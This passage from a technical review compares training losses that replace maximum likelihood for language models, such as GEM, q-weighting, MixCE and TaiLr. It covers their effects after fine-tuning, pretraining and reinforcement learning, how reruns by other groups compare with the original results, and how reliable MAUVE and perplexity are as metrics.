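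| MATH500 | 78.2 (46.9) | 77.9 (49.6) | 79.7 (45.7) |
| Minerva | 31.1 (13.2) | 33.8 (13.3) | 37.1 (12.5) |
| GSM8K | 79.0 (54.2) | 73.9 (56.1) | 82.5 (48.7) |

TOFU had the highest coverage for every model on every benchmark, usually with slightly lower single-attempt success. But the MLE models sampled at a temperature of 1 and the others at 0.3, because the results for GEM and TOFU varied too much at 1. One wrong token can ruin a long solution, and both losses stop raising the probability of already likely tokens sooner than MLE does. At 0.3, a fully trained GEM model would behave like an MLE model at 0.43, which may be why its single-attempt success was higher and its coverage lower on GSM8K. The table therefore compares combinations of loss and temperature, not losses alone.

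Two groups tested whether keeping outputs varied during SFT improves results after reinforcement learning, and their findings on GEM conflict. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned two models and then trained them with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. With Llama-3.2-3B, GEM lowered self-BLEU from 43.1 to 38.5, but its average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was lower than MLE's, at 20.6% against 22.3% after fine-tuning and 32.7% against 35.7% after GRPO. GEM also trailed MLE at both stages with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model.

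They argue that GEM flattens the model's predictions for tokens that should stay certain, such as digits and fixed phrases. Their loss adds a penalty of (q − ½)² on the observed token, but only where the model's two or three likeliest tokens hold a fairly small share of the probability. Models trained with this loss scored slightly below those trained with MLE after SFT, but above them after reinforcement learning, by 2.1 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. The advantage for Llama disappeared with less suitable settings for where the penalty applies.

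The same tests show the drawback of sharpening. After SFT, Qwen scored 54.2% when trained with the weight q and 43.3% when trained with MLE. After reinforcement learning, the MLE model scored higher, with 56.0% against 55.4%.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with long solutions and found GEM better than MLE at both stages. They also tested their own method, CurioSFT, which uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. It raises the teacher's temperature to between 1.1 and 1.5, with higher values where the teacher's predictions are less certain. An extra loss pulls the model's log-probability for the observed token towards the teacher's. Because raising the temperature preserves the ranking of tokens, the method spreads probability mainly over tokens that were already plausible. The extra computation made each training step about a quarter slower.

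| Training | Token entropy | Accuracy after SFT (%) | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.15 | 21.2 | – |
| MLE | 0.31 | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 58.7 |

GEM had the highest entropy but CurioSFT had the best results, so more entropy did not mean more accuracy. The MLE model had twice the entropy of the base model, although Wang and colleagues describe entropy as collapsing during SFT. This increase fits Skobelev and Fithian's finding that fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's outputs.

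Different sampling settings may explain part of the disagreement about GEM. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, while Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 on five of their eight benchmarks, and a model with a flatter output distribution makes more mistakes at that temperature. This would explain GEM's lower accuracy after SFT, but it less easily explains the gap that remained after reinforcement learning.

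## Pretraining, fine-tuning and model strength: when each loss wins

Weighting by q, the model's own probability for the observed token, made fine-tuned models better at mathematics but worse at factual questions. Alternative losses often help in one setting and hurt in another, and much depends on what the model already knows when training with the new loss begins.

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues tested this idea with 8 pretrained models on 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. They measured a model's familiarity with a task as the average probability it gave to the tokens of the training examples before fine-tuning. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 to 0.6 for medical questions and 0.01 to 0.07 for puzzles with words drawn as ASCII art.

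### A family of losses between MLE and greedy output

Most of the losses they compare belong to one family,

(1 − q^s)/s,

where the exponent s is a setting. As s approaches 0, the loss becomes −log q, and at s = 1 it is 1 − q, the expected-accuracy loss. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies the family to models that fill in masked tokens, calls it generalised cross-entropy and credits it to Zhang and Sabuncu (2018). One token can never cost more than 1/s under this loss, whereas −log q has no upper limit.

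The token weight is q^s, so the gradient on the observed token's logit has size q^s(1 − q), which is largest at q = s/(1 + s). This maximum is at a probability near 0 for MLE (s = 0), at 0.5 for s = 1, and near 0.91 for s = 10. At s = 10, a token with a probability of 0.6 has a weight of only 0.006. For s < 1, the optimum is p at temperature 1 − s, as for GOLD. Once s reaches 1, only the most common token remains.

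Li and colleagues also tried a simpler change that keeps the log loss but skips every observed token to which the model assigns a probability below 0.2. In the shared example, a model that started at p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would skip the third token and move towards (0.67, 0.33, 0), the distribution that top-p sampling gives with a threshold of 0.9.

### Strong and weak starting models

The table shows typical results after one pass through the training data. The scores are percentages, averaged over the benchmarks in each domain.

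| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | MLE | Weight q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Seven low-resource languages | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

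In mathematics, training with the weight q beat MLE for all four models, by 4 to 16 points. In medicine, the two losses were within two points of each other for every model. On the puzzles, models trained with the weight q solved none, and their answers resembled the correct ones less than before training. For Qwen2.5-7B, similarity on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 45 to 10 with the weight q and rose to 82 with MLE.

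The best exponent s also depended on the task. Mathematics scores rose with s until about s = 1 and then stayed level up to s = 10. Puzzle scores were highest at s = 0.1, the smallest value tested, and fell quickly as s approached 1.

Larger models gained more from the weight q. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on 140,000 general instructions, then had an automatic judge compare each q-trained model's answers with those of the same model trained with MLE. The q-trained model won 42% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. However, the runs also differed in learning rate, which was 50 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

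Differences in decoding also complicate the comparison across domains. Li and colleagues sampled mathematics answers at temperature 1 but used greedy decoding (temperature 0) for medicine and the puzzles. Sharpening helps a model sampled at temperature 1 and matters much less under greedy decoding, so part of the gain in mathematics may come from the decoding rule. They did not test whether an MLE-trained model would catch up at a lower temperature. Noisy sampling cannot explain why the weight q was beaten on the puzzles, so that finding is firmer.

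### Wrong tokens in the training data

Li and colleagues explain the reversal with an argument about the first steps of fine-tuning. Suppose each prefix has one true next token t, while the training text contains token x, which may be an error. If each logit can move independently, a small training step changes the probability of t at the rate

w(qₓ) · qₜ · (D − qₜ − qₓ + Σq²),

where w is the token weight and D is 1 if x = t and 0 otherwise. If x is wrong, the rate is negative whenever t and x together hold more than half of the probability.

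For example, a model might give the true token a probability of 0.9, an error 0.01 and a third token 0.09. When the training text contains the true token, gradient descent on the logits raises that token's probability at a rate of 0.016 under MLE, and 0.015 if the gradient is weighted by q, the model's probability of the training token. When the text contains the error, the true token's probability falls at a rate of 0.083 under MLE and 0.0008 with the weight q. One error therefore cancels the benefit of about five correct tokens under MLE, and the weight q raises the true token's probability faster on average once more than roughly 2% of the tokens are wrong.

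An untrained model gives all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary the same probability. The weight q is then 1/32,000, so the model learns 32,000 times more slowly than under MLE, and MLE is better unless almost every training token is wrong.

The theorem thus requires both a strong model and enough errors in the data. With clean data, MLE is faster in both cases. The assumption of one true next token suits a calculation much better than a story. In a story, a rare word may be a good choice, and a weight that suppresses errors also suppresses that word.

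Li and colleagues tested the role of errors by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. With clean labels, MLE reached 95.0% and training with the weight q reached 93.4%. After they corrupted some of the labels, MLE fell to 27.0%, which is close to chance on questions with four options, while training with q still reached 91.6%. MLE's fall fits the argument, but its size is suspicious. They describe the corruption as small, in which case the right answer would still be the most common label and an MLE-trained model should usually choose it.

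### How a loss with a degenerate optimum can help

Weighting the loss by q improved mathematics scores, even though its population optimum produces only the most common token. One reason is that training stops before reaching that optimum. At q = p, the average MLE gradient is zero, while the q-weighted loss still pushes each logit by pᵢ(pᵢ − Σp²). In the shared example, these pushes are 0.084, −0.048 and −0.036, and applying them once at full size moves the distribution only from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.63, 0.28, 0.09).

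Similar prefixes share parameters in a network, so these pushes can accumulate quickly. A short run therefore limits the damage but does not rule out the collapse that Hu and colleagues observed.

A sharper distribution also helps on mathematics benchmarks, where a single wrong token can ruin a solution. If a model picks such a token 1% of the time, only 5% of its 300-token solutions contain none. At a rate of 0.2%, 55% contain none. Reducing these errors can greatly raise accuracy even if the model learns no new mathematics.

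One experiment supports this interpretation. Li and colleagues ranked the training tokens by their probability under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before fine-tuning, then trained on only part of the ranking. Training on the top 10% of tokens gave the best results with −log q, −q and log(1 − q), which puts even more weight on likely tokens. The model already predicted these tokens with near certainty, so they are unlikely to have taught it new methods. Training on only the least likely tokens sharply reduced performance.

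The log loss with the 0.2 threshold scored within a point of the weight q for three mathematics models and beat it by 1.7 points for the fourth. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens, and the full collapse at the population optimum is unnecessary. With the threshold, a developer can get this benefit and keep some variety among the likely tokens.

### Cross-entropy as a reward

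Pretraining starts from a random network, the weakest possible model, so the same reasoning favours MLE. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Diversity or Precision?*, 2025) nevertheless found that small changes to the loss can help. They pretrained models with several variants of the loss, then applied reinforcement learning to see which variant gave the best starting point.

They first show that cross-entropy is already a form of policy gradient. Treat each next-token prediction as a complete episode, in which the model draws a token a and receives a reward r(a). The gradient of the average reward is

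Σ q(a) r(a) ∇log q(a).

If the reward is 1/q(x) for sampling the observed token x and 0 for any other token, only the term for x remains in the expected policy gradient. Its probability q(x) cancels the reward, leaving ∇log q(x), the MLE gradient. The reward for sampling x is therefore about 1.67 when q(x) is 0.6 and 1,000 when q(x) is 0.001.

Wu and colleagues replace the reward for the observed token with

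(1/q)^((1 − q)^b),

which is the same as giving it the token weight q^(1 − (1 − q)^b). Setting b = 0 gives MLE. They tested b = −0.25, which increases the reward and sharpens the distribution, and b = 0.5, which reduces the reward and flattens it.

Both variants are close to MLE. The weight stays between 1 and about 1.14 for b = −0.25, and between about 0.81 and 1 for b = 0.5. In the shared example, the optimum moves the third token's probability from 0.100 to 0.094 under one variant and 0.106 under the other. This fits the reported finding that held-out perplexity ended up similar for every variant. The weight also approaches 1 as q approaches 0, so an untrained model learns as fast as under MLE.

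Two further variants change the reward for wrong tokens. The first gives −0.1 to each token outside the model's 100 most likely. This adds a tenth of those tokens' total probability to the loss and strengthens the downward push on each of them by about a tenth. The second gives +0.1 to wrong tokens among the 100 most likely, to preserve plausible alternatives.

### Does a sharper model learn better from reinforcement?

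Wu and colleagues pretrained two ordinary models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and three mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The largest had 20 billion parameters and used about 1 billion per token. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of mostly general text. They then trained the models with 4, 10 and 20 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning content, followed by 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics.

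Even before reinforcement learning, the sharper variant's average score over 19 benchmarks was 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than MLE's at four of the five model sizes and 0.1 points lower at 1 billion parameters. The next table shows the average accuracy of a single attempt on six mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

| Model size | MLE | Sharper (b = −0.25) | Flatter (b = 0.5) | Penalty outside top 100 | Bonus inside top 100 |
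|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 20.5 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| 10 billion | 14.4 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 14.7 |
| 20 billion | 34.8 | 36.1 | 32.4 | 36.0 | 34.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a sharper pretrained distribution gives reinforcement learning a better start. Results from the two mixture-of-experts models support this, with gains of 1.3 and 1.8 points. Results from the 4-billion-parameter model do not, since all four variants beat MLE by similar amounts and the flatter one did as well as the sharper one. There is only one figure per condition, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point gap is noise.

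Wu and colleagues found evidence against the opposite view, that a more varied model gives reinforcement learning more answers to build on. The flatter models lost their entropy early in reinforcement learning, and their answers became much shorter at the same time. Yet the flatter 20-billion-parameter model was the most likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts, at 68.0% against 67.5% for the sharper model and 65.6% for MLE. It had kept more variety, but more of its attempts failed.

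The fine-tuning experiments with GEM, which flattens predictions, also gave conflicting results on whether variety helps later reinforcement learning. Results with the penalty on tokens outside the top 100 may partly reconcile them. This penalty barely changes the choice among the 100 likeliest tokens, yet it matched or beat the sharper variant on the 10- and 20-billion-parameter models. Removing nonsense may therefore matter more than concentrating probability on the top answer. However, the bonus for plausible alternatives did not help consistently, which counts against the idea that more variety among good tokens is useful in itself.

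Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 throughout reinforcement learning. They did not try a slightly lower temperature with the MLE model, which might give the same head start without a new pretraining run.

### The cost of changing the pretraining loss

Testing four variants and MLE at five sizes took 25 pretraining runs and 12.5 trillion tokens in total, but covered only two values of b and one size of bonus and penalty. Results from small models also did not reliably predict results at larger sizes, since the sharper variant trailed MLE at the smallest size and led at the others. A poorly chosen loss parameter can waste months of computing in pretraining, compared with hours in fine-tuning.

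Losses that strongly discount unlikely tokens, such as the q-weighted loss and the Brier loss, can barely begin learning from a random network. The log loss with the 0.2 threshold gives no gradient there, because no token's probability reaches the threshold. Developers could begin with MLE and switch later, but they would have to choose when.

A new loss would also weaken perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity could still be computed, but it would penalise any deliberate sharpening or flattening of the model's predicted distribution. Developers also use the loss of small models to predict that of larger ones, because cross-entropy has fallen along a power law as models grew. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports signs that this law breaks down at very large scales, where the loss falls more slowly than expected. The paper splits cross-entropy into three parts and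 finds, across 32 models, that only one of them follows a power law. Even so, anyone who pretrains with a different loss has to establish a new law for it.

Cross-entropy is still the standard loss for pretraining. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses "pretraining" to mean optimising the next-token cross-entropy loss, and *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes it in the same way.

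Several recent proposals change the prediction task or add a second objective. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) trains the model to predict several target tokens at once, still with a cross-entropy loss. *NITP* (2026) adds an objective for the model's internal representations to make optimisation more stable. In *Beyond Tokens* (2026), Iyer, Somani and colleagues group words such as "mom" and "mother" into one concept, because next-token training counts a synonym of the observed word as an error. They report lower perplexity and better performance on unfamiliar kinds of text.

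Direct tests of new pretraining losses have used much smaller training runs than those behind leading commercial models. Roulet and colleagues found no meaningful gain from an entmax loss at 1.2 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues found gains of a point or two with a loss very close to MLE. Companies disclose little about how they train their largest models, so some could have changed the loss without announcing it.

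Li and colleagues suggest a less risky use, which is to switch late in pretraining to a loss that discounts unlikely tokens. By then the model is strong, and many of the tokens in web text to which it still assigns low probability may be noise. They did not test this, and the switch would slow the learning of rare facts.

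## Reruns, tuned decoding and metrics: how well the gains on open-ended text hold up

Most of the losses proposed in place of MLE sharpen or flatten the model's distribution, as temperature does, so a comparison at a single decoding setting can mislead. If the new model writes better but less varied text, lowering the MLE model's temperature may have the same effect without a new loss. A fair test samples each model at many settings, plots quality against diversity and checks whether one curve lies above the other at every level of diversity.

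### The temperature sweep as a baseline

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Caccia and colleagues, 2018) proposed this test for generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a text GAN, a generator writes text, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell it from real text, and the generator trains to fool the discriminator. Because the generator trains on its own output, researchers hoped that GANs would avoid exposure bias.

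Most of the early GAN papers measured only quality. One common test took "real" text from a small LSTM with random parameters and scored each model by how improbable its samples were under that LSTM. The figures are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| MLE, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
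| MLE, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| MLE, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The MLE model scored worse than all four GANs at a sampling temperature of 1 and better than all of them at 0.4. It scored best near zero, where it generated the same sentence every time, so the score is useless on its own.

Caccia and colleagues then compared whole quality-diversity curves, in a design that favoured the GANs. They built their own GAN from the best features of published ones and tried 300 configurations of it, but gave the MLE model only a sixth as many trials. They measured quality and diversity on news sentences in two ways: with BLEU against self-BLEU, and with two extra language models, one trained on real text to score the samples and one trained on the samples to score real text.

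MLE beat every GAN trained with reinforcement learning at every level of diversity, on both the synthetic task and news. One method without reinforcement learning matched MLE on the synthetic task but fell behind on news. The best GAN configurations had small learning rates and long MLE pretraining, so they stayed closest to the MLE solution. The generator's entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, which suggests that much of the GANs' apparent gain in quality came from sharpening the output distribution. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) repeated the comparison with scores that combine quality and diversity and again found MLE best.

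A temperature sweep is a fairly easy baseline to beat. It adjusts each next-token distribution separately, which distorts the distribution over whole texts. Caccia and colleagues got slightly better trade-offs from two slower methods, a random version of beam search and discarding samples to which the model assigns low probability. A new loss that only just beats the sweep might therefore do worse than MLE with the best decoding.

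But they tested only temperatures of 1 or lower, because they saw no value in raising the entropy of an MLE model. Their result is therefore weak evidence about losses meant to raise coverage, and the sweeps by Verine and colleagues are a better source for those.

Few other tests of the newer losses include a curve across decoding settings. The story test of TaiLr and the main test of EMO each used one decoding setting for all models. Zhang and colleagues tuned top-p separately for MLE and MixCE but reported only the best point for each. With the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText, MixCE's lead over MLE in MAUVE fell from 0.26 under unbiased sampling to 0.02 under tuned top-p.

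### Reruns by other groups

Papers that propose a new loss usually rerun older losses as baselines. The next table collects these reruns for TaiLr, MixCE, loss truncation and the square-root form of GOLD. MAUVE scores are multiplied by 100, and the second row averages twelve comparisons.

| Rerun | MLE | TaiLr | MixCE | Loss truncation | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verine and colleagues: stories, OLMo-1B (MAUVE) | 10.4 | 8.7 | – | 7.4 | 0.5 |
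| Ren and colleagues: six datasets, GPT-2 and OPT (MAUVE) | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.8 | – | – |
| Shao and colleagues: English–German (BLEU) | 27.61 | 27.95 | 27.75 | – | – |
| Shao and colleagues: English–French (BLEU) | 41.92 | 42.12 | 42.03 | – | – |
| Shao and colleagues: news summaries (ROUGE-L) | 36.41 | 36.06 | 36.85 | – | – |

The first two rows cover sampled, open-ended text and show almost no gain. TaiLr raised MAUVE on stories by about eight points in its original paper but lost 1.7 points in the rerun with OLMo-1B. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, TaiLr beat MLE on five of six datasets with GPT-2 but on only one of six with OPT. MixCE beat MLE on five of the six with GPT-2 and three with OPT.

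With beam search, the gains over MLE on translation and summarisation are small. MixCE improved scores on all three tasks by 0.11 to 0.44 points. TaiLr gained 0.34 BLEU on English–German and 0.20 on English–French, but scored below MLE on all three ROUGE measures for news summaries.

Negative results have replicated better than positive ones. Ji et al. and Verine et al. both found that loss truncation scored below MLE on stories and that GOLD did far worse still. The two groups used different models and different decoding methods.

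### Why the reruns disagree with the originals

The choice of η may explain why Ren and colleagues found a smaller gain in their rerun. Zhang and colleagues found that the best η on WikiText was 0.1 for all three sizes of GPT-2, and MAUVE for the smallest model rose from 0.67 to 0.93. Ren and colleagues found a gain of half a point on WikiText-103, but they tried no η below 0.7, so their rerun cannot refute the original claim.

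For stories, the grid was closer to the right range, since Zhang and colleagues had chosen 0.5 or 0.7. MixCE was still 0.6 to 0.9 points behind MLE in the rerun, whereas it was 2 to 7 points ahead in the original.

Ren and colleagues used the same grid for TaiLr. If the grid refers to γ itself, every value they tried was at least 0.7, while 0.00001 worked best on stories in the original paper. Verine and colleagues used 0.00001 and still found no gain, so the choice of γ does not fully explain the lack of improvement.

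Decoding does not obviously explain the rest of the difference. At such a small γ, TaiLr mostly discounts tokens that top-p removes anyway, so it should help more under unbiased sampling than under top-p. The results show the opposite, with a gain in the original test under top-p at 0.95 and a loss in the rerun under unbiased sampling. The model may matter more, since the original test fine-tuned BART, which is smaller and older than OLMo-1B and has a different architecture.

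Gains over MLE can also shrink as training data grows. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on different numbers of texts. On stories, MixCE's MAUVE score was 0.07 higher than MLE's with 10,000 or 25,000 texts, 0.04 higher with 50,000 and 0.02 higher with 100,000. An MLE model trained on more data probably makes fewer errors for another loss to correct. On WikiText, though, the gap stayed above 0.2 at every size.

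Baselines tend to be tuned less carefully than the method a paper proposes. In the papers that introduced EMO and the coverage losses, the older losses were run with only a few hyperparameter settings or a single one. Caccia and colleagues instead gave the GAN six times as many trials as the maximum-likelihood model, which makes their negative result for GANs unusually convincing.

One of the reruns suggests that MAUVE may hide some of the effect. Ren and colleagues tested the losses on text from GPT-2 Large. The samples' perplexity under GPT-2 Large was 114.5 for MLE, 95.2 for TaiLr and 79.5 for MixCE, so both losses made the text much more plausible under that model. MAUVE barely changed, from 77.5 for MLE to 77.4 for TaiLr and 78.4 for MixCE.

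### How far MAUVE can be trusted

MAUVE scores from different papers are not comparable. On WritingPrompts stories, MLE-trained models scored 0.85 to 0.89 in tests by Zhang and colleagues, 0.84 by Ren and colleagues, 0.56 by Ji and colleagues and 0.10 by Verine and colleagues. OLMo-1B is unlikely to write much worse stories than a small GPT-2, so the gap probably reflects differences in text length, sample size and settings. It is many times larger than the gains in dispute.

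Length has the best-documented effect on MAUVE scores. *MAUVE* (2021), the paper that introduced the score, reports that it falls as generated texts get longer and treats this as desirable, because quality does decline with length. But length also affects the score when quality is constant. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, split human messages at their median length and got a MAUVE of 0.06 between the shorter and longer halves. Zhang and colleagues compared a set of texts with a copy that had one extra line break after each text, and got a score below 0.01.

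The number of texts also matters. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, compared two sets of human sentences and got scores from below 0.8 to almost 1, depending on the number of sentences and clusters used. Even with fixed settings, the score varies between runs. *RankGen* (2022) reports scores between 0.759 and 0.803 for five runs of one model, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

MAUVE also depends on the model that turns texts into vectors. In the standard setup, the vector comes from the last token, and *SOL* reports that replacing the beginning of each text with random tokens hardly changes the score. It also reports that this score falls to zero only when more than half the tokens are repeats, while a version that averages over all tokens falls almost to zero at 10%. The standard score may therefore miss moderate repetition, one of the two faults that the new losses are meant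 to fix. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) adds that weaker embedding models can inflate the score, and that some popular ones cut texts off after 75 to 256 tokens.

In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) edited human passages and measured how much the MAUVE score changed. They expressed each change in standard deviations of the score between two sets of unedited human text. With GPT-2 vectors, inserting contradictions changed MAUVE by 27.6 standard deviations and faithful paraphrasing changed it by 27.3, but shuffling the words changed it by only 1.1. The same version of MAUVE ranked two diffusion models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing from left to right, above GPT-2, although human readers ranked them below it.

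They also reanalysed the human judgements collected for the original MAUVE paper, which cover eight combinations of GPT-2 size and decoding method. The rank correlation between MAUVE and readers' judgements of how human the text seemed was −0.21 with GPT-2 vectors and 0.90 with vectors from ELECTRA, another pretrained model. The original paper had reported close agreement with readers. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor GPT-2 result to the length of the text window. They too are promoting their own measure, and eight systems are few, but the difference between the two correlations is too large to ignore.

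### Controlling for length

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove these effects with a controlled version of MAUVE, which compares 10,000 random fragments of the human texts with 10,000 of the generated texts, all of equal length. They used random fragments instead of just cutting every text to the same length because the score also depends on whether a text has a proper ending. The next table shows the results for GPT-2 Large under unbiased sampling, with fragments of 100 tokens for WikiText and 300 for the other two datasets. The last column gives the share of human judgements that favoured MixCE, excluding ties.

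| Dataset | MAUVE, MLE | MAUVE, MixCE | Controlled, MLE | Controlled, MixCE | Readers for MixCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 61% |
| WebText | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 64% |
| WritingPrompts | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 48% |

With the control, every model had a MAUVE score of at least 0.90 on every dataset, and two sets of human fragments scored 0.96 or 0.97 against each other. This leaves a narrow range for telling models apart, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the control weakens MAUVE's ability to do so.

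The largest gain in the ordinary score, on WikiText, disappeared. The difference between the two models must have come from something outside the fragments, perhaps how texts end or the short texts that the procedure leaves out. Length alone does not explain it. The human texts averaged 125 words, the MLE texts 115 and the MixCE texts 89, so MixCE, which had the higher score, was further from the human length.

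Readers preferred MixCE on WikiText, where controlled MAUVE showed no difference, and had no preference on stories, where MixCE scored higher on both versions of MAUVE. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their four automatic measures matched the human results.

They also chose η by its MAUVE score on a development set and then reported MAUVE on a test set. The separate test set prevents them from rewarding a lucky run, but the search can still favour values of η that suit MAUVE's quirks. Under unbiased sampling, they could choose among eight values of η for MixCE but had nothing to tune for MLE. Coherence is more independent evidence because they didn't use it to choose η. With fragments of equal length, MixCE kept its lead in coherence on WebText, at 0.569 against 0.536 for GPT-2 Large, but on WikiText the lead was only 0.001.

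Older measures such as BLEU have similar problems. When Caccia and colleagues lowered an MLE model's temperature slightly, until its BLEU score equalled that of the training text, the samples were often incoherent. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower it further, until the score for five-word sequences was twice that of real text.

### What average cross-entropy hides

Held-out perplexity is more reproducible than MAUVE, but it averages over all tokens, so a few very improbable ones can dominate it. Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, recommend also reporting the median and 95th-percentile token loss.

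The shared example shows why the median moves differently from the mean. A model with q = p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a mean loss of 0.90 and a median loss of 0.51, which is the loss on the top token. The MixCE optimum at η = 0.5, about (0.68, 0.25, 0.07), has a slightly higher mean of 0.91 and a much lower median of 0.39.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern in distillation. They trained a 34-million-parameter teacher model on simple children's stories, then trained students of the same size on its next-token probabilities, keeping only the K most likely tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 graded 200 continuations per model on a scale of 1 to 5.

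| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained with MLE | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student with the worst mean loss got the highest score. Over 15 checkpoints of the teacher and its students, the rank correlation with the judge's score was −0.19 for the mean loss and −0.91 for the median. Over 18 checkpoints trained with ordinary MLE, which differed only in size, learning rate and training time, the correlation for the mean was −0.98. Perplexity therefore ranks MLE models well but becomes unreliable when the training objective changes, as it does when researchers compare training losses.

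Despite these results, the median loss is not a good measure of generated text. In the shared example, a model that always picks the top token has a median loss of zero, so a collapsed model can score well. The judge graded each story separately, so it could not penalise a lack of variety across stories. Guo and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.8 from the 40 most likely tokens, which hides the tail errors that show up in the mean loss and the 95th percentile. The best student beat the student trained on all tokens by more than the margin of error, but its lead over the teacher was within that margin.

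In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 invented facts. The mean loss rose by 60% late in training, but the share of wrong greedy answers rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. Most of the highest losses came from fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model predicted a question mark instead of the answer. It could answer differently worded questions about the same facts. A rising mean loss can reflect a narrow problem with format rather than a general decline. Guo and colleagues still recommend the mean for judging calibration or rare tokens. Their experiments used small models.

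### Weighing the evidence

Human comparisons are the best evidence that text reads better, but they are weak evidence of diversity because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model could win them by repeating a few excellent texts. Individual judgements are also noisy. On WebText, all three judges agreed on 24% of the pairs and gave three different answers on another 24%. If they had chosen at random in the same overall proportions, they would have agreed on about 13% and given three different answers on about 20%. Over hundreds of judgements, the preference for MixCE is still too large to be chance, but it holds only against unbiased sampling from MLE.

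Comparisons with well-decoded MLE text, such as those for unlikelihood training and entmax, were less favourable to the new losses.

Automatic scores rank next. They can detect a lack of variety, which readers of single texts cannot, but a difference of a few points in MAUVE means little unless it holds when the text length, vectors or research group changes. MixCE's gain on WebText comes closest to meeting this standard. Under unbiased sampling, MixCE beat MLE on ordinary and controlled MAUVE and on coherence, and readers preferred it. Ren and colleagues also found small gains of 0.6 and 0.8 points. With tuned top-p, however, MLE was slightly ahead for two of the three sizes of GPT-2. EMO's lead over MLE is larger than run-to-run noise.

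Synthetic tests are good evidence about how a loss works, because only they measure the distance to the true distribution exactly, but they are poor evidence about how much it will help. In the 1,000-word artificial language that Zhang and colleagues built from web text, the average divergence from the true transition table fell by 8% with exact MixCE and by 2% with the approximate version used in practice. TaiLr's gain nearly vanished when the known source was GPT-2 Medium instead of a small LSTM.

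Several of the most striking claims each seem to rest on one research group's experiments. These include EMO's lead in MAUVE, TaiLr's much smaller build-up of errors on self-generated text, and the advantage of the Brier loss when the input is perturbed. The claim that λ-PR raises recall on stories without losing precision was supported by only one model, OLMo-1B, and did not hold for the larger models in the same paper.
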